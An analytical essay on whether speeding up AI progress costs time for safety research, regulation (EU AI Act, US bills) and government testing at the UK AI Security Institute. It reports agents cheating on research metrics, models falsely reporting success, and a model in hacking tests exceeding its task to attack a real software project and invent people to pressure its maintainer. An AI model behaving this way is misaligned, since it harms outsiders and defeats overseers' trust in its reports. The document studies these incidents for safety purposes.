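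In both cases, people have done 100 units of work on friendly AI by the time unfriendly AI arrives, because they always do a tenth as much work on friendly AI as on unfriendly AI. The speedup is uniform, so the optimist's argument implies that it does no harm. But 100 units are only 5% of what friendly AI needs, so the world in this example is heading for disaster unless something changes its course, and growth leaves 65 fewer years for that to happen. If such a change has a 1% chance of occurring in any year, it has a 63% chance of occurring within 100 years but only a 30% chance within 35. Dai allowed that growth might raise the yearly chance, but he doubted that it would nearly triple, which is what it would take to make up for the lost years.

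Yudkowsky added that the change would most likely come from the movement of people worried about such problems, which was then growing faster than the economy. Another commenter replied that what matters is how strongly the movement's growth responds to economic growth, and guessed that it responds less than one for one. If that is right, part of the movement's growth depends on calendar time rather than economic growth, and Dai's argument works even if no safety research has to be done in sequence.

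Katja Grace, who also studied the future of AI, objected that growth should make research less parallel. She argued that if the economy grows while the population does not, each person gets more done in a lifetime, so growth is more like adding hours to everyone's day than speeding up the clock. One researcher can then do in sequence what several would otherwise have done side by side, each starting from scratch.

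The objection applies to only some of the causes of faster AI research in 2026. Hiring a thousand more engineers lets a company do more research in parallel, whereas coding agents that let a scientist run a week's experiments in a day also speed up her serial research. In Soares's model, a rate increase of 1.25 brings AGI forward to 20.8 years from now, so the pieces that take 25 years will be ready in time only if AI tools speed them up by a factor of at least 1.2. That is plausible if researchers spend most of their time running experiments, but less so if they spend most of it interpreting the results.

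Christiano had a different complaint, which was that the argument against growth relied on too many claims at once:

1. What matters most for the future is whether humanity gets friendly or unfriendly AI.
2. This will happen quite soon, and relevant work is already under way.
3. The outcome depends mainly on having a theory of how an AI's goals can remain stable.
4. That theory is hard mainly because its steps are serial.
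5. A 1% boost to the economy noticeably changes how parallel AI research is.

He gave each of the five claims at most even odds and put the chance that all were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can make an event look improbable, even the moon landing, by splitting one path to it into many steps. Yudkowsky thought the second claim was irrelevant, and his odds for the other four multiply to between a half and two thirds.

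Much of Christiano's chain no longer applies when the question is about AI research instead of the whole economy. Asking what would be lost if the AI industry sped up already assumes that AI matters and that the relevant work has begun, and the link from growth to AI research is no longer needed. The remaining questions are whether safety depends on a theory and whether that theory has to be developed in sequence. If each has a probability of one half, the most Christiano would allow, there is a one-in-four chance that something like Soares's model is right, which is high when the loss could be total.

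Christiano also argued in favor of growth because wars and accidents speed up less than the things people are trying to do. Fewer wars and accidents therefore occur before any given technology arrives, and the same is true of asteroid impacts.

### Work done close to the danger

Many people who reject Soares's conclusion believe that the most useful safety research happens late, when researchers can study nearly dangerous systems. Bostrom's advice to hurry to that point and then pause rests on this belief. Ord argues that early work tends to be worth less because people are "nearsighted with respect to time". A researcher who starts early may later find that she worked on the wrong part of the problem, or on a part that mainstream AI research would have solved anyway.

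Christiano estimated the size of this loss in a 2023 reply to Conjecture. He thought most safety work at the time was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe would be, though he put the average gap lower. He also expected that making AI look a year more advanced today would bring the most powerful systems forward by only about half a year, because investment, hardware and the training of new researchers take time. The world would lose a year now and get half a year back later, which would balance out if a late year is worth twice as much as an early one. Christiano nevertheless believed that faster progress had probably been harmful on balance since around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. His calculation also depends on progress slowing down afterwards, because none of the lost time is recovered if all future milestones arrive six months earlier.

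Discounting early months makes sense for divisible work, but if a piece of serial research takes 25 years, the first year is as necessary as the last, even if it seems to achieve little at the time. So anyone who thinks early months are nearly worthless has to believe either that safety research has no long serial pieces or that those pieces cannot begin until advanced systems exist. In the second case, serial research is a triggered process, so it loses time in a rate increase but not in a shift.

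Even if late safety work is the best, it does not follow that researchers should hurry towards it. In *“Endgame Safety” for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes imagines a colleague who wants help with a question about AI capabilities because the answer would be useful for safety research. Byrnes would refuse, because somebody will publish the answer eventually, and until then the colleague can work on something else or plan for each possible answer.

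### Deep ideas from machines

When Soares published his model, nobody knew whether an AI system could come up with the kind of idea that he thought took humans generations. Mathematical work from 2026 provides some evidence.

In October, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed, implies that for many optimisation problems it is intractable to improve even slightly on a standard method's approximation. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes her first impression that the proof relies on a "completely new bizarre code", a way of encoding information that differed from both codes she compared it with. Another of the results, about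 building quantum operations, was the opposite of what most experts had expected. A third speeds up matrix multiplication using a completely different approach from earlier records.

According to Aaronson (2026) in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models in November to prove a generalised form of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859. The evening before, someone at dinner had asked Aaronson whether such a proof was still several years away. Three days after the proof, Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of another famous conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, within hours of each other. Researchers had regarded this conjecture as a warm-up for the P versus NP problem since the late 1970s (Aaronson, 2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

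Some mathematicians could compare AI's pace directly with their own. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes seeing an AI result on a problem that had taken up a couple of years of graduate school. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out their own milestone result because of rumours that an AI proof was coming.

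This casts doubt on the 25 years in the toy model. Soares based his expectation on how long people take to replace one set of concepts with another, but in at least one field machines have now produced a strange and fruitful construction without needing a new generation of researchers. Suppose AI can take over the serial pieces after 20 years and work on them ten times as fast as people do. The five years left on each piece then take six months, well before AGI arrives in year 26. With a two-year shift, AI takes over after 18 years and does the remaining seven years of work in about eight months. It still finishes more than five years before AGI, so the lost time does no harm.

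One reason for caution is that the autumn's proofs answered questions people had already asked. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* reports that in August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company's model Astra was not "building new branches of mathematics, or posing interesting new conjectures". Brown also said that attempts at other major problems had failed so far. The autumn's proofs soon made that out of date, but they are weaker evidence against the remark about new branches. Khot had stated the Unique Games Conjecture precisely, and mathematicians had worked on it for years before a machine proved it. Soares believed that safety research had not reached this stage, because nobody yet knew what a solution would look like.

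The other reason is that a computer can check a proof. The Unique Games proof came with a version for Lean, a program that verifies each logical step, and the Riemann proof ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean code. Aaronson noted the day after the October release that people seemed to have understood almost none of the proofs, and Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without AI. Mathematicians could still be confident that the theorem was true. Nobody has a program that can verify that a powerful model will not deceive its makers. Computers can also check proofs about software, but only if somebody first states the desired property exactly.

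### Safety research done by AI

AI systems already carry out some safety research on their own, and they do it quickly when there is a score to improve. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude the open problem of how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. People will face this problem when they supervise AI that is more capable than they are. A score of 0 means the strong model does no better than its teacher, and 1 means it does as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

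The agents also cheated in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. Some, for instance, worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score went up. When the researchers tried one of the best methods on a much larger Anthropic model, they found no improvement that they could distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving from having and testing ideas to designing measurements that agents can safely optimise. The experiments also still take some serial time, because each training run on these small models took up to two hours and extra agents cannot shorten a run.

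*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) extended the approach to ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery of the user. Depending on the behaviour, the agents' best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one. They also did better than ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, on average overtaking the best human ideas after six hours. The comparison somewhat favoured the agents, because the people had up to eight hours each to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results. Giving the agents a human idea to start from did not help them. The researchers excluded the 2.4% of 1,601 runs in which a monitor found cheating.

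Chen and colleagues picked these failures partly because benchmarks can measure them, and they limit their conclusion to failures that researchers already understand well. This part of safety research probably speeds up at least as much as AI progress does, but it is unclear how much of safety research it represents. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* acknowledges that measuring success in alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is "enormously challenging".

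*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A task is crisp if people can verify success, as with a proof, and fuzzy if experts may reasonably disagree about the answer. Safety research contains fuzzy tasks that people are bad at judging, such as deciding what a test on a weaker model implies about a stronger one, or combining many such findings into a single estimate of the danger.

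Combining findings is hard because they may share errors. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten rely on the same doubtful assumption, it could be as high as 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect papers by AI agents to share more errors than papers by people, because the agents have the same training. They also expect the errors to be harder to spot, because training rewards agents for work that looks right to a human reviewer. They cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success on 29%.

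Other sciences recover from bad judgement through further work. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, and gave the idea up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Their mistake harmed nobody, but an overconfident AI safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error. A speedup increases this risk wherever finding errors takes calendar time.

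The leading plan for automating safety research also proceeds in sequence. Each generation of AI helps to establish that the next one is safe, and the next one then takes over the work. AI might speed up this research without speeding up people's decisions about whether to trust it. If people need four months to review each assessment, they can keep up when a new generation appears every six months. If the rate of progress doubles, a new generation appears every three months, and reviewers either fall behind or let AI do more of the judging.

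The prospect of automation also changes the value of human research done now. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) contrasts two possibilities. If human research merely adds to what AI will produce later, losing a few months of it hardly matters. If it multiplies what AI produces, for instance because people who understand a problem can direct and judge the agents better, each bit of progress today might be worth ten times as much later. Vladimir Nesov leans towards the second possibility in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* (2025). He argues that even theories that people could not make useful for decades are worth starting, because AI can continue from wherever people stop. If so, a shift takes away valuable months of human research before that handover.

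*You should delay engineering heavy research* recommends leaving laborious programming until AI can do it, but starting early on work that depends on ideas spreading between people, such as introducing a new research agenda or influencing a policy debate. Forethought expects building a strong AI safety community in China to take a long time. AI agents might write the founding paper of a new field in an afternoon, but other scientists and officials would still need time to read it, argue about it and decide to act on it.

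## Legislation and the EU AI Act, 2021 to 2028

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, when the best-known language model was GPT-3. The Act's last major duties will apply on 2 August 2028, more than seven years later. Lawmaking is an obvious candidate for a process that keeps calendar time, but the Act's stages were slow for different reasons, some of which are easier to change than others.

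The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans a few uses and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose between job applicants. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), the Commission's proposal distinguished only between levels of risk. The chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, came later, when the European Parliament negotiated the text with the Council, which represents the member states' governments.

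### From proposal to publication

The EU published the finished Act on 12 July 2024, almost 39 months after the proposal, which was slow by EU standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) calculated that in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, laws took 17 months on average if Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading, and 39 months if they needed a second. The AI Act needed only one reading but took about as long as the average law that needed two.

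Much of that time went on reaching agreement within each institution. The governments agreed on a common position in December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT launched, and Parliament agreed on its own in June 2023. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, says the EU "scrambled" to adapt the Act to generative models. Parliament and the governments reached a deal in December 2023.

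Negotiators could not have taken much longer, because Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament in June 2024. Table.Media's *Emergency procedure to ensure adoption until the election* describes the resulting rush. In January, 102 laws were still unfinished, and negotiators had to agree on them by 9 February so that lawyers and translators could finish the texts before Parliament's last session in April. Negotiators had agreed on the AI Act two months before the February deadline.

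The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but most of its duties were set to apply later. The bans applied after six months and the duties for general-purpose models after a year. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. Companies, national authorities and the people writing technical standards were supposed to use this time to prepare.

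### Technical standards

The Act states many of its duties in general terms, such as the requirement that a high-risk system be accurate and robust. A technical standard turns such a duty into procedures a company can follow and an inspector can check. Companies don't have to use the standards, but the law presumes that a company complies if it follows a *harmonised standard*, one the EU has listed in its Official Journal. Without a standard, each company has to work out how to prove that its system is accurate enough.

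CEN and CENELEC write these standards at the Commission's request. Their members are the national standards bodies of 34 European countries (Euronews, 2025), and a joint committee they set up in 2021 does the work on AI. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes hundreds of experts from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods and who may take part. Smith also mentions that resources were short and that the task was new, since existing international work did not cover some of the Act's requirements.

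The steps also have to happen in order. Experts write a draft, working groups comment on it, a public enquiry collects objections from every member country, and the national bodies then hold a formal vote. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then checks whether the standard reflects the law before listing it in the Official Journal. Adding experts does little to shorten this sequence and may even lengthen it, because more people then have to agree.

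The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, before Parliament had settled its position on the Act, and set a deadline of April 2025, which CEN and CENELEC missed. The Commission renewed the request in June 2025 with a new deadline, which the Parliament's researchers give as August 2025 and a Council of the EU timeline gives as August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed the new deadline too, whichever date is right.

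In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures. A small group of experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in the public enquiry would skip the formal vote, with any remaining comments left for the next version. The first standard, on how companies manage quality, appeared in October 2026, 41 months after the original request. That is longer than Parliament and the Council took to adopt the Act. The other standards were still unfinished. The Commission had not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models and instead referred their makers to a code of practice.

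### A postponement in eight months

By late 2025, it was clear that the high-risk duties would apply before companies had standards to follow. On 19 November, the Commission proposed postponing the duties. Parliament adopted its amendments in March 2026, and negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records that Parliament approved the final text on 16 June. The Council approved it on 29 June. The amending law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied.

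The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late standards and member states' delay in setting up national authorities. The deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before, and the deadline for AI built into products is 2 August 2028, a year later.

The procedure took a little over eight months, about a fifth of the time the original Act needed. The same institutions used the same procedure, so most of the difference came from the content of the law and how badly the participants wanted it. Lawmaking still runs on calendar time, but it does not have to take 39 months. In the example with a 36-month response window, an eight-month law would be ready in time if AI progress sped up by a factor of less than 4.5, while a 39-month law would be late even without a speedup.

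Changing a date is easier than writing a new duty, and many companies and governments wanted this change. However, the amending law also contains a new ban. Since 2 December 2026, companies may not sell AI systems in the EU that are intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that could foreseeably make such material and lack adequate safeguards. The ban took effect about a year after the Commission proposed the amending law, so the EU can prohibit something new fairly quickly, at least when the harm is narrow and almost nobody defends it.

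Whether the 16 months are a loss depends on how useful the duties are. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only postponed this problem instead of fixing it. On that view, the delay does little harm. But if the duties protect job applicants and borrowers, legislators gave up 16 months of that protection, almost three times as much as a six-month shift would take away.

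Part of this loss will outlast the delay. If a company lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply, it can keep selling more units without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Every system that comes onto the market during the extra 16 months can benefit from this. If systems came out six months earlier, those otherwise due in the half-year after the deadline could benefit too.

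### The same dates with AI six months ahead

If every AI milestone since early 2021 had come six months earlier, the EU's main dates would probably have stayed the same, because the election date was fixed and the Act's waiting periods ran from its publication. Each stage would then have been six months further behind AI. For each date, the table gives one leading model that companies had released or announced by then, and one that they would have released or announced by then with the shift.

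| Stage | Date | Actual model | With a 6-month shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | GPT-3 | Codex, which writes computer code |
| Parliament and Council reach a deal | December 2023 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
| Act enters into force | August 2024 | GPT-4o | o1, which reasons at length before answering |
| General-purpose duties begin | August 2025 | o3 | Gemini 3 |
| Commission proposes the postponement | November 2025 | Gemini 3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
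| Original date for stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Models due by February 2027 |

The duties for general-purpose models began 32 months after the launch of ChatGPT, and with the shift they would have begun 38 months after it. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems will begin 60 months after the launch, or 66 with the shift. The duties for AI built into products will begin 68 months after it, or 74 with the shift.

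A six-month shift would have mattered most around the final vote. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs stricter management, if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024. It was the first prominent model to make such thresholds less reliable by doing more calculation when it runs. Six months earlier, it would have come out on 12 March 2024, the day before Parliament voted on the Act. Legislators would have known that their threshold might be a poor measure, but they would have had almost no time to change it before the election.

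On the other hand, the shift would have moved ChatGPT's release from November 2022 to May, giving negotiators about 18 months instead of 12 to write rules for such models before the December 2023 deal. An earlier warning helps even when the law can't be finished sooner, because people can spend longer on the text.

A speedup that begins now would bring no such benefit for duties already written. In December 2026, the duties for stand-alone systems are 12 months away and those for AI in products are 20 months away. A six-month shift would put both six months further behind AI. If AI progress instead ran 1.25 times as fast, companies would make 15 months of ordinary progress before the first date and 25 before the second, so the duties would fall three and five months further behind.

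### The American calendar

In the United States, elections limit the time for passing laws more strictly. Each Congress lasts two years, and a bill that has not become law by the end must be reintroduced in the next one. The present Congress ends in January 2027, when the Democrats take control.

The first steps in legislation can be very quick. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, describes how the debate in Washington changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, in April 2026. Two House members, a Republican and a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June and introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. *Congress moves at tech pace* remarks that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress on any subject.

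The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has introduced many AI bills but enacted few. In December 2025, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2025) listed only one new law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which punishes people who publish intimate images, real or AI-made, without consent. President Trump signed it in May 2025, about a year and a half before the EU's ban on tools for making such images took effect.

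By early December 2026 there were three serious proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, and none had become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the US Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before each release. The FRONTIER Act, which its Democratic sponsor has since revised, sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

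The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that would directly address the speed of AI progress. It would let a government testing centre limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities. The government could order an emergency halt almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months later. Hashim and colleagues call this 18-month delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in April 2027, a year after the Mythos announcement, most of it would begin in October 2028, 30 months after that warning. The response in the earlier example also took 30 months, and it came late once progress sped up by a factor of just over 1.2.

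With a six-month shift, Anthropic would have announced Mythos in October 2025. If Congress had reacted equally fast, members would have introduced the FRONTIER Act in January 2026, with almost a year left to pass it instead of five months. That might have led to an earlier law. But if the sitting Congress was unwilling to pass a law in either case, the wait from the announcement to the new Congress in January 2027 would have grown from nine months to fifteen.

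The White House is less constrained by the legislative calendar. In the first week of December, its SI Force gave developers of the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues also say the MONITOR Act's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Executive action can therefore start within weeks, though a later president can usually end it just as quickly.

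### How long rules take

After a statute passes, an agency often still has to write the detailed rules. Measurements of how long American agencies take differ widely, partly because researchers start counting at different points. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports a study by the consumer group Public Citizen, which counted from a rule's first appearance on the government's agenda. Rules with large economic effects took about two and a half years, and almost four years at the Environmental Protection Agency.

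Other researchers count from the published draft and find much shorter times. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) describes work by Yackee and Yackee, who found a median of 12 months and a mean of 18 months. The Cato Institute's *What Regulatory Ossification* gives a median of 401 days from initial notice to final rule. In its sample, 46% of rules took less than a year and about 11% took more than five years. Cato argues that the notorious delays occur at particular agencies, not across the federal government.

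Public Citizen's starting point is better for comparing a rule with an approaching danger, because the danger keeps approaching while an agency prepares its draft. The kind of rule also matters, and safety rules can be very slow. Safety+Health's *Road to rulemaking* cites a government audit which found that workplace safety standards took more than seven years on average, and in some cases 19. With a 36-month response window, a rule that takes 13 months is ready in time if AI progress speeds up by a factor of less than about 2.8. For a rule that takes two and a half years, the limit is 1.2, and a seven-year rule is late even with no speedup.

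Rules for advanced AI are more likely to resemble the slow cases than the median, because they are technical and contested and have few precedents. The AI Act took more than twice as long as the average EU law of its type. The 18 months in the SAFE AI Act would therefore be quick for a new regulator, even one that already had the skilled staff it needed.

### The pacing problem and its critics

Gary Marchant's "pacing problem" offers a general explanation for these delays. Technology advances continuously, while law advances in separate steps that each require many people to agree.

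Many people in the policy debate accept this diagnosis. In a statement supporting the FRONTIER Act, collected by Capitol Releases, Andrew Freedman of the organisation Fathom said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with". He proposed that the government stop trying to write perfect rules and rely on competing independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world results. The EU's experience gives some reason to doubt this approach, because the EU also left technical detail out of its law and assigned it to outside experts, whose standards became the slowest part of the process. Competing firms might work faster than a committee that needs consensus, but someone would still have to decide what they should verify.

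One criticism of the pacing theory is that laws passed later may be better. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described the dilemma of when to regulate a technology. It is easy to control early on, when nobody knows what harm it will do, and hard to control by the time people know. The AI Act illustrates the advantage of waiting. If it had taken the average 17 months, the EU would have finished it in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Governments were already discussing general-purpose systems by then, but the Act would almost certainly have had weaker rules for them. It would have needed a major amendment within a year or two.

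A uniform speedup preserves only part of this advantage. Legislators learn earlier what new models can do, because the models come earlier. Learning from how a law is applied still takes months of inspections, complaints and court cases. The amending law, for example, draws on experience with the parts of the AI Act that already applied. If AI had been six months ahead, officials would usually have had less of that experience, and never more, when a given model appeared.

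Another criticism is that some existing law usually applies to new technology. The American judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that the internet no more needed its own branch of law than horses did. Fraud, negligence and product-safety law apply to an AI system from the day it is released, so a speedup does not delay them. The amending law partly reflects this view. It removes most machinery from the AI Act's high-risk regime and relies on the EU's existing machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements for AI. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that even the new ban on sexual images overlaps with older rules.

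Existing law is a weaker defence against the dangers that most worry AI safety researchers. Much of it punishes harm or compensates for it after the event, which is little use if the harm is catastrophic. The SAFE AI Act would require a company to test a model before using it internally, which existing law rarely does.

The AI Act is now existing law for general-purpose models, since the postponement did not affect their providers' duties. The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported on the first cases that might lead to enforcement. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It could act within months because legislators had passed the Act two years earlier.

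OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-out in July 2026, and the Commission's new powers under the Act took effect within weeks. If AI progress had come six months earlier, the disclosure would have come in January, and the Commission would have had to wait more than six months before it could fine the maker of any general-purpose model under the Act.

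## Regulatory skill and the UK AI Security Institute

A power to fine AI companies is useful only if officials can tell a dangerous model from a harmless one. When ChatGPT came out, few governments employed people who could. The British government set out to build this skill in November 2023, when it founded what is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute tests the most advanced models, often before release. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) counts similar bodies in ten other countries.

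### The first three years

AISI started quickly. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and early February 2024, and by then it had begun testing models before release. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical staff and had published Inspect, its testing software. These early tests measured what a model knew about hacking, chemistry and biology, and how easily a user could get round its safeguards. Late that year AISI and its American counterpart, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release.

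In 2025 AISI took up harder questions, such as whether a model could copy itself onto other computers or was deliberately doing badly on a test. By November it was also checking whether an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5 would act against its users' intentions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) described the methods for this in April 2026, almost two and a half years after the institute began.

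Some knowledge comes only from testing one generation of models after another. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, drew on two years of work with more than 30 systems. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's testers needed minutes to find a general way round one model's safety rules but several hours for a model of a later generation, a roughly 40-fold improvement. A new institute could have measured the time for the later model, but it would not have known whether safeguards were getting better or worse.

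By March 2026 AISI had over 100 technical staff and access agreements with the major developers, according to DSIT (2026), its parent ministry. That year it began to run long simulated attacks on whole computer networks and test the systems AI companies use to monitor their own agents. So a state with money and political will can run its first tests within three months, but needs about two years before it can describe a trend.

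### What money can speed up

The government gave AISI £240 million in its June 2025 spending plans, as Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports, and promised £120 million more in October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money pays for computing power, among other things. A model can do more when it is given more computing power during a test, so a test that uses too little may make it look safer than it is. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) summarises AISI's research on this and quotes the institute's warning that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

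The government can also spend money on higher salaries, though AISI still pays less than the private sector. Jobsgopublic's *Director AISI*, from around June 2026, lists a salary of £100,000 to £162,500 for a new director. Many AI researchers would have to take a large pay cut to accept the job.

Hiring was slow for a different reason. The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that AI specialists usually expect to start work within a week of applying, but the British civil service normally has to fill posts by open competition. AISI asked for an exemption in 2024. The Commission first let it hire a small number of people under set conditions, then extended the exemption after watching how AISI used it. A larger budget would not have shortened this trial, because the Commission wanted to see AISI use the exemption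 responsibly before trusting it further.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, hired more slowly. It closed applications for its first technical posts in March 2024 and aimed for new staff to start in the autumn. The Commission planned for more than 140 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators, so the figure is not comparable with AISI's 100 technical staff.

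People hired by exemption may not stay long. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) shows that AISI's Head of Testing started in April 2025 on a 24-month temporary appointment. Unless the government extends it, the institute will lose someone in April 2027 who has seen two years of new models. The institute's leadership has also changed. Adam Beaumont signed its review of 2025 as director, but eleven months later de Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as its directors. The government can pay for replacements, but they will not have seen the same models.

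AISI also depends on trust, because it cannot legally compel a company to hand over a model. In September 2026, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount, the White House asked the leading American companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. If a new generation of models appears every six months, 17 days is about a tenth of the time available for studying one. A law could require companies to provide access, but Parliament would first have to pass it.

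### A model attacks a real software project

In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two simulated networks for hacking tests. Seven models made 122 attempts in total. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' misuse filters. In ten attempts, a model went beyond its task and acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

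The behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. The team was relying on general monitoring because nobody had built a system to watch the tests while they ran.

AISI acknowledged that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. Four days before the behaviour began, it had published a finding that models cheated in all of its tests of hacking ability. Its staff knew that models would break rules to succeed, but they had not yet redesigned the tests to account for this.

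AISI published a first account on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It paused its riskiest hacking tests while it restricted internet access, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume, although some of the security work was unfinished. The institute therefore lost about two months of work that gives it experience.

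Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) on 23 October. They replayed the situation in simulations and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the test. It also attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to believe that nothing is real.

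Twelve weeks passed between the alarm and this advice, and by then at least two newer models were available for testing. One was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the successor to a model in the July tests. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra made unsanctioned attacks of this kind in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The other was from Anthropic. AISI (2026) found that newer Claude models attacked less than Mythos 5 but more often said they were being tested, so it is hard to know how much they had improved.

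AISI did apply part of the lesson within two months, when it tested Astra for the behaviour that had surprised it in July. That is quick for a government body, but it would look slow if new models appeared every month.

### Model generations and months

An optimist can fairly say that much of this learning comes sooner when AI progress speeds up. If Mythos 5 had been ready six months earlier, the incident would probably have happened in January, and the investigation would have followed in April. AISI would also have tested the same earlier models beforehand. But it would have had six fewer months to hire, gain practice and build trust with companies.

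Suppose a new generation of models appears every six months, and the sixth from now, due at month 36, is dangerous. After a six-month shift, the dangerous model arrives at month 30, but it is still the sixth, so testers see as many generations as before. If the shift takes six months to happen, as Ord's reasoning suggests, the first two generations arrive at three-month intervals and later ones at six-month intervals again.

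With a rate increase of 1.25, the dangerous model is again the sixth and arrives at month 28.8, but every generation now lasts only 4.8 months. If testers need three months to learn from a model, as AISI did between July and October, they have 1.8 months instead of three to use the lesson before the next model arrives.

At the faster rate, a tester on a 24-month appointment would see five generations of models instead of four, but she would have less time for each. The July incident suggests that this time matters, because AISI's mistake was to keep a rule that had worked well with earlier models. Seeing many generations can even make testers overconfident if they have no time to ask what has changed.

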